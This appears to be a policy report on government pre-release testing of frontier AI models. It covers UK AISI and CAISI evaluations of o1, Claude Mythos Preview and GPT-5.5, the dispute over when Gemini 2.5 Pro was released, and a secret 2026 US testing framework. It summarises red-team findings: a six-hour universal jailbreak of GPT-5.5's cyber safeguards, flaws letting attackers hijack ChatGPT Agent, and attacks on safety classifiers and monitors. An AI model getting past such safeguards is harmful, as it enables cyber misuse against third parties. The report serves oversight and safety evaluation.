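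The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, which gives a rough check on how stable such scores are. It solved 36% of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in their November report and 46% in the o1 report a month later. Its score on the American machine learning tasks fell from 57% to no more than 49%. The first round used a pre-release version of Sonnet and the second used the released one, and the testers may also have changed their software in between. Whatever the cause, these changes were about as large as most of the gaps between o1 and its rivals. The results therefore support a broad judgement that o1 was in the same class as existing models, but not a precise ranking.

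The findings were therefore mostly reassuring for OpenAI. The extra cryptography results may have been new to it, and it gained an outside view of how o1 compared with a competitor's models. There is no public sign that it changed anything in response. In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) said in one sentence that the institutes had tested "a version" of the model, but it left out the results and described no fix or delay arising from them. That is unsurprising, because the test measured capabilities and found little new. The findings reached OpenAI in time to affect the launch but gave it no strong reason to postpone, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would have treated bad news.

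### A harder test for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By 2026 the tasks that had challenged o1 were too easy. The UK institute had built a much longer exercise called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. An AI agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from one machine to another and take data from a protected database. The exercise has 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones to measure partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

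Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results are consistent with Anthropic's decision to limit access to the model, but the institute did not say whether its findings influenced that decision or led to changes to the model.

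Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected rivals to take another six to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos'. OpenAI released one within a few weeks. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute two checkpoints: one it described as representative of the launch version, and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI received a similar pair.

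OpenAI first reported the British results in the GPT-5.5 system card, which listed one complete run of The Last Ones in ten attempts. The institute published its own account on 30 April, with different figures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives them as two complete runs in ten and a 71.4% success rate on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Two weeks later the institute published another set of results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which Shah (2026) covered that week in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

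| Published account (2026) | GPT-5.5: expert tasks | GPT-5.5: complete runs | Mythos Preview: expert tasks | Mythos Preview: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on Mythos Preview, April | – | – | 73% | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5, 30 April, as reported by The Decoder | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI, 13 May | – | 3 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |

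Mythos Preview rose from three runs to six at least partly because the institute tested a newer checkpoint. The institute gave no reason in its May post for GPT-5.5's rise from two to three. It may have repeated the exercise, tested a later version or improved the software around the model. Anyone quoting a single figure for GPT-5.5 should therefore say which account it comes from.

### What ten attempts can show

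One complete run is enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, at least on that simulated network, so it doesn't matter for this question whether GPT-5.5 succeeded once, twice or three times. The result was news in April 2026 because no model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview.

However, ten attempts are far too few to rank the two models, so the claim that Mythos Preview was ahead on this exercise had almost no statistical support. If each model had a one-in-four chance of finishing on any attempt, their scores after ten attempts each would still differ about four times in five. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts, and from about 7% to 65% for one that succeeds three times.

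Failing every attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't carry out the attack. GPT-5.4, the previous OpenAI model, never completed the exercise, but it may have had a small chance of succeeding each time. A model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

Average progress is more informative than the count of complete runs, because every attempt yields a number of steps even if the model does not finish. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps, well above the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged. These results suggest that the two models belonged to the same new class of capability.

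The sample of expert-level tasks is larger, but still small. All the percentages in the published accounts fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts in total. If that is right, the gap between 71.4% and 68.6% is three attempts. The system card gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way for GPT-5.5's earlier score, so the institute was right to treat the two models as tied.

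The exact order matters less to someone defending a network than to the companies, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and nobody reacts to the failures, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real security team might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. More attempts would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't show how the model would do against active defenders, so the institute limited its conclusion to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

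Other features of the test lowered the results. UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. Some of the institute's shorter tests had also become too easy to distinguish between the best models. In its May post, it reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its standard cyber set, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the institute could no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. It is building harder exercises with active defences.

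CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 sound milder. The American institute found that the model beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and at discovering software flaws, but cyber experts who worked with it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model built for programming. In British tests, however, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to do. Both findings can be right if GPT-5.5 was mainly more persistent, so that it was only slightly better at each separate task but much better at stringing many of them together. OpenAI attributed its model's gains in similar exercises to persistence. Readers would have had a less accurate picture of the advance if only one of the two institutes had tested the model.

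### The weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards

The UK institute also tested whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop people from using these abilities. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests that the model should refuse. After six hours of work, the institute's experts found a single approach that got harmful answers to all of them, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent.

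OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this in the system card. It also hired other outside experts to attack the safeguards, and reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those experts had found and OpenAI had verified. This is some evidence that the safeguards improved, but the claim covers only the attacks found by OpenAI's hired testers, so it does not establish whether the safeguards would have stopped the institute's attack.

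The first of the three questions has the clearest answer here. OpenAI learned that its safeguards had a general weakness that skilled people could find in less than a working day. It presumably did not know this, or it would have fixed the weakness before submitting the model. OpenAI learned less from the capability results, because GPT-5.5 had already completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks in the company's own tests, against 11 for GPT-5.4, and Irregular, a private security firm, had also found a clear improvement. OpenAI placed the model in its "High" category for cyber risk, as it had with the two previous models, and judged that it fell short of "Critical", the category above. The institute could add a comparison with Mythos Preview, which OpenAI could not easily make itself because Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access.

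OpenAI changed the safeguards before release, evidently because of the institute's findings. It may have delayed the release by some days to make the updates, but the system card gives no timetable that would show this. It did not wait for the institute to confirm that the changes had fixed the problem. A working test version and a few more days might have been enough for that, and OpenAI has not publicly explained why it went ahead without them.

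The six-hour jailbreak is a reason to restrict who can use a model, because if experts can defeat safeguards that easily, limiting access can prevent some misuse that the safeguards can't. The Decoder suggested that the results might instead mean Anthropic's extra caution with Mythos Preview was unnecessary, since OpenAI had put a model of similar ability on general sale. But OpenAI partly accepted the case for restricting access, as it placed the fewest restrictions on cyber work by defenders whose identity it had checked. It also monitors accounts and can ban users who seem to be planning attacks, so a successful jailbreak would not necessarily give a criminal lasting access.

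### The version tested and the version released

In both cases, the testers examined a slightly different system from the one the public later received. The early version of o1 handled tools badly, which probably made the model look weaker than it was. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described the main checkpoint as representative of the launch version, but the safeguards changed after the British attack. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April and planned to repeat its tests on the released model because the versions differed slightly.

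In later tests of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for an earlier one. That increase alone could be luck, since two equally capable checkpoints could show a gap at least that wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed UK AISI's second exercise, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had previously finished this simulated attack on an industrial control system. Together the results make a real improvement likely, and the institute concluded that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change" its estimates of frontier capabilities.

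A model's name therefore does not reliably identify the version that was tested. When a developer fixes problems the testers found, the released version can differ even more from the tested one, because the testers have not seen the fixes. The only way to close this gap is to test the model again after the fixes, as the UK institute tried to do with GPT-5.5.

### Fixes credited to the institutes in September 2025

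Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025, the year before GPT-5.5, are better evidence that developers act on findings. Each company described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in its systems and what it had done about them.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. A sophisticated attacker could have exploited them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. This looks like the clearest success of government testing so far, but it was not strictly a pre-deployment test, because CAISI used early access to learn how the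 system worked and then attacked the released version. The early access may have made the later discovery possible.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting with OpenAI about once a week. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to repair the product, correct how it enforced its rules, or retrain the filters that detect dangerous content. By the end, the institute judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its experts could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, but developing one now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

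For these tests, OpenAI gave the institute far more access than a customer gets. It shared unfinished versions of its safeguards, a model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access let the testers find flaws faster, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder for a real attacker to discover. The number of flaws found this way overstates the danger to the public, but it is a good measure of how much the developer learned.

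Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The institutes tested these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found weaknesses both before and after release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company patched some weaknesses individually, but redesigned the structure of its safeguards after one attack exposed a more general fault. This is a larger change than any on record for o1 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic did not say whether it made the redesign before a particular release or held a model back to complete it.

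OpenAI wrote that continuing work with the institutes could go deeper than "one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and Anthropic similarly found that sustained access let outsiders uncover more complex weaknesses. This conclusion is convenient for developers, since continuous testing need not delay a launch, but the record supports it. The o1 testers had a single limited period, and their work led to no publicly known changes, whereas the biological safeguards improved over months of repeated attacks by the testers and repairs by the company.

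The institutes endorsed these accounts but added little to them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and thanks the companies for the depth of access. The endorsements make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fixes. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and neither institute published its own list of findings alongside them, so outsiders cannot tell how many reported weaknesses the companies left unfixed.

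## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the question of when a release begins

Nobody disputes when OpenAI released o1 and GPT-5.5, so it is easy to tell which tests came before release. This is harder for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could use it from March 2025, but Google did not call it generally available until June. Google gave the model to the UK institute at some point after the March launch. Critics accused Google of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it had kept all its commitments. Much of the disagreement is about which day counts as the release.

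### From "experimental" to generally available

Google launched the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks and said it was immediately available in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app. Within days Google also opened it to the app's free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to an August 2025 report in TIME. Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until three weeks after the launch.

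| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the experimental version to AI Studio users and app subscribers |
| 4 April | Google starts a paid preview for developers; the free version stays available |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and mentions outside testers for the first time |
| 6 May and 5 June | Google releases new preview versions |
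| 17 June | Google declares the model stable and generally available |
| After 25 March, exact date undisclosed | Google gives the model to the UK institute |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish their letter; Google confirms the institute's involvement |

The dates of the successive versions come from Google's changelog for developers. Campaigners date the start of the preview to 16 April, the day the card appeared, but the changelog is the better authority. The version that Google declared stable in June was one the public had already been using for twelve days as a preview. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, told developers that it had "no changes from the 06-05 preview".

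### The accusation

Journalists were the first to ask about government testing. In April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered Fortune's question about whether it had submitted the model to the UK or US institute. The silence was notable because Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK institute.

In July a member of Parliament asked the government whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with every major developer (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She did not say whether Google had kept its commitments or when the institute had received the model, though her department ran the institute and presumably knew the date.

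On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, had signed it, and three more have signed since. They came from both Houses at Westminster and from the devolved legislatures. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) relies mainly on the last of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess their models' risks. The signatories called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to treat a publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their work.

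The campaigners also relied on the promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model, but they overstated the text. They wrote in their letter that Google had committed to safety tests with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", but the Seoul text only asks companies to consider the results of such evaluations. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful. It argues that Google broke the "spirit" of the promise on risk assessment, and alleges an explicit violation only over Google's silence about governments.

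The second charge is stronger, because Google left a direct question about government testing unanswered from April to August and so hardly explained the government's role. Google could argue that the clause sets no deadline and does not require a separate explanation for each model. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold sensitive commercial details, but that exception belongs to a neighbouring promise about transparency, and Google did not publicly invoke it.

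### Google's reply

Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model before anyone outside the company could use it. In April a spokesperson told Fortune that this testing included "assurance evaluations", Google's term for tests by staff outside the team that develops the model. In an interview that TIME later recounted, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the missing model card by saying that the launch was experimental and that the company had already run its safety tests. Google releases experimental versions in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model, then publishes the card at the production launch.

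Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that, when the first card appeared, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The company promised a fuller technical report once the whole model family was generally available. It kept to that schedule. On the day of general availability in June, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) referred readers to a technical report.

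In response to the parliamentarians, Google told Fortune that it puts its models through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by UK AISI and other outsiders, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the private testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Google therefore never claimed that UK AISI had tested the model before its public release.

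Google's safety framework provides a further defence, though the company made little of it in public. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions, and alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model developed before its next round of tests will stay under the critical level. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that, by this reasoning, its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous. This was consistent with later tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level.

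It did, however, reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. In Google's newest set of cyber challenges, the March version solved 11 of 28 at medium difficulty and 4 of 12 at the level of an experienced professional. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its precautions. The alert weakens the defence a little, because the safety margin had begun to shrink with this model, which is when outside testers would have been most useful. If Google finished the cyber tests before launch, as Doshi's account implies, it knew about the alert for a month before the public did.

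Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google had not finished its testing at launch. He said it was also possible that the tests were complete and Google had a new policy of withholding the results. The card gives no dates for the tests, so readers cannot tell from it which explanation is right. Google also did not publish what outsiders found about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reporting "solely on internal evaluations" in that part of the card.

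In an online discussion of the letter, one commenter was less troubled by the late card and preferred a deadline a month after launch, because a launch-day deadline would push safety staff to rush their tests. Another replied that the delay mattered mainly as evidence that Google had not tested thoroughly before launch and had involved no outsiders. The second commenter may be right, since Google has not publicly dated any outside test of this model to before 25 March, but its April statement did not rule such tests out.

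### Three meanings of "release"

A release could begin when any outside user can get the model, when paying customers can, or when the developer declares it generally available. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these happened on different dates.

| Release begins with | Date (2025) | First model card | UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for any outside user | 25 March | 22 days after release | After release |
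| Access for paying customers: app subscribers | 25 March | 22 days after release | After release |
| Access for paying customers: developers billed by use | 4 April | 12 days after release | Before release only if Google gave access within ten days of the launch |
| Google's label of general availability | 17 June | 62 days before release | Before release if Google gave access by 16 June |

If Google had given the institute the model on 1 May (the real date is unknown), a critic could correctly say that the institute received it 37 days after the public did, and Google could correctly say that the institute had it 47 days before general availability. The same test could be described as a check on a product already in use or as a submission before release, depending on which date counts as the release.

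Google seems to have used the more generous meaning when it described its private testers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, asked developers about outside testing before deployment. Google answered that testers, whom it paid and did not name, had used the 6 May preview with its safety filters off. The longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks. Some of this testing may have taken place before 6 May, but by then the March version had been public for six weeks. Google's answers concern civil society and commercial organisations, so they do not establish when the UK institute had access.

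General availability is a poor starting point for a safety promise. The label means that businesses can rely on a model, but people already had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before it became generally available on 17 June. Doshi wrote that companies including Snap had been using the latest versions in their products for weeks. Some models never reach general availability. A footnote to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents, describes Gemini 2.0 Pro as "released as an experimental model only". Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down the following March, and its changelog records no stable version in between. If release means general availability, neither model was ever released, and a promise to test models before release would never have required Google to test them.

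Payment has little to do with risk either, because a hacker can do as much harm with a free account as with a paid one, apart from lower limits on use. The date when payment began is also ambiguous. Gemini subscribers were already paying for an app that included the model on 25 March, but developers could not pay for higher limits until 4 April.

Dating a release from the start of public access best fits the purpose of testing, since misuse becomes possible once strangers can use the model. It also fits the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google promised reports on major "public" releases. Google's approach would be more persuasive for a real trial, in which a few hundred people use a model under close watch and the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong. It is much less persuasive once the company offers the model to everyone with the app. *AI giants are shying from safety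 pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups saw Google's "novel way to release new models" as a way to avoid its commitments.

By that definition, the institute tested the model after release, according to Google's own account. That alone did not breach the Seoul commitments, which did not require a government test. Google has not disclosed whether the American institute received the model.

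Changes between versions further complicate the question. By June Google had released three: the March original, which it also sold as the April preview, and the updates of 6 May and 5 June. It has not disclosed which version the UK institute tested. If the institute tested the March version in April, it did so after that version's release but before the other two were released. Google treated the first two versions as similar, repeating only some of its cyber tests for the May update and relying on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities.

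### Google's practice after Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google now publishes its model cards much sooner, without waiting for general availability. In its list, the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are dated 18 November 2025 and 19 February 2026, the days those models launched as previews. In practice, this resolves much of the parliamentarians' complaint about the "experimental" label.

Disclosure about testers improved more slowly. The May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions "third party external testers" without naming them or any government. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. If the premise of the MP's January 2026 question was right, the UK institute also had early access to Gemini 3, which would be a return to testing before launch.

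The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, dated 11 December 2025, promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models for three years. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It sets no date by which access must begin, so Google could comply by providing a model after releasing it publicly.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously, unveiling it on 30 September 2026 to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The company, which has an agreement with CAISI, announced that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). This is a submission before release if release means access for the general public, but if access for selected customers counts, the order depends on whether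 the government or the partners received the model first. Google again gave cyber defenders first access in October, with Gemini 4 Carbon (Constantin 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

Google's documentation has also grown. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on "Independent External Safety Testing", work with other third parties, and outside tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Google still chooses whom to involve. On the web page for its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises to bring in external parties "where required or appropriate", which does not commit it to any particular government or deadline.

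Hassabis has since proposed a firmer rule than his company follows. In July 2026 he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, Semafor reported. Such a rule would still have to define "launch". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the deadline would have been 23 February 2025 if launch means public access, and 18 May if it means general availability.

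## The American agreements of 2026 and the unpublished testing framework

CAISI has announced five agreements, including Google's. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, a few months before the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Under President Trump the centre kept both agreements but renegotiated them to reflect his administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A month later Trump ordered a second arrangement, led by security agencies, for models with advanced hacking abilities. The outline of the CAISI agreements is public, but the administration has kept the rules of the second arrangement secret, even from a non-profit that sued to see them.

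### What the CAISI agreements provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarises the three agreements of 5 May in a few paragraphs. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to carry out related research. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. As written, the agreements give CAISI much of the access that the UK institute asked for in its first year.

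NIST published a summary of the agreements but not their text. The summary contains no deadline for giving access, no minimum testing period and no definition of the models that count, and it leaves open whether CAISI may publish its findings. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the administration also did not disclose what controls, if any, might follow a worrying result. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the subjects of the tests.

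The same item reports that the companies "agreed to submit models for evaluation prior to release". NIST makes a weaker claim, that the agreements "enable" such evaluations. Sunak's speech at Bletchley and the chair's statement differed in a similar way. A company could sign such an agreement and withhold a particular model from evaluation without breaking any published term.

The older agreements are no easier to check. A spokesperson said they are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list the changes. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation,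 according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The 2024 and 2026 announcements do not name Meta or Amazon, which both signed the White House and Seoul commitments. They also name no Chinese developer, though CAISI has published an evaluation of a model from China's DeepSeek. A company not named may still have an undisclosed agreement, or may give CAISI a model without one.

### The executive order of June 2026

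Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could have their models assessed and give the government early access.

The framework concerns "covered frontier models", which the order defines only by their "advanced cyber capabilities", not by size, cost or computing power. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. A model that gave unusually good help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under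 its own agreements.

Under the order, the government seeks access to a model up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe the period as running up to public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A hospital or bank, for example, could use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals had anything similar. If a developer planned to give a covered model to such partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September.

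For covered models, this largely avoids the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the government gets access before selected customers do, whatever the company calls the later launch. But the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days of testing would still comply with its text.

The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although NIST had announced in May that the centre, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

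Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but section 5 preserves their existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models. A developer could therefore decline a voluntary review without breaching the order but still have reason to fear the consequences.

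Accounts disagree on whether an earlier draft, which the White House shelved in May, would have made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a plan for 90 days of mandatory testing. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* compares the draft with the signed order and reports that both were voluntary and ruled out licensing. The second account is more reliable on this point because it is based on the wording of the two texts. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but both versions exclude that.

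Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations" that require agencies to act together, but that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds the aims of protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the country ahead in AI. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took a similar position in October, when he warned against overregulation and urged closer work with industry.

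### A framework that only companies have seen

On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the tests would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported the confirmation but gave no details of the framework's contents. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

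The administration briefed the industry the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Google had reportedly received an invitation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. The companies whose models the government would test therefore had a chance to discuss rules that the public could not read. No official list shows which companies agreed to take part.

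Forlini described the text as a draft, while the White House called it final. The copy the government later identified in court is dated 31 July, which supports the White House's account, though agencies may have revised it since.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor this, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

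Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The text of the order counts against that view, but the export controls on Anthropic are evidence for it, because they showed that the government could take a model off the market by other means.

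The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more specific criticism that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although the status gives a company access to tools its competitors lack. The federation proposes that research centres that work for the government and take no money from AI developers should assess the models, and that NIST should publish the criteria for partners. It concedes that an extra assessor would add delay and expense, but such centres already have secure facilities, so the classified tests could stay classified.

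There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A published threshold could help a hostile state judge how well American models can hack, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because a rule on how many days the government gets, or on how a company can contest a decision, would not help an attacker much.

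### The dispute over the documents

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, made roughly this distinction when it sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified thresholds. In a court declaration, Protect Democracy (2026) quoted the office's reply of 17 August, which cited "limited resources" and gave no date for releasing any documents.

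Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies shut out of early access cannot find out why. It also notes that the government has named no statute as the framework's legal basis. The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), goes further, describing the executive branch as choosing which companies can release their products. The text of the order gives the executive branch no such power, but while the framework is unpublished, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how the order works in practice.

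In September the White House science office released 132 pages. Almost everything of substance was blacked out, according to the AI researcher Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then narrowed the request to a few categories of records. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any of the records it had found. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information on 2 November, reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the parties.

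The government had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, describes the list, which covers 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
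| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

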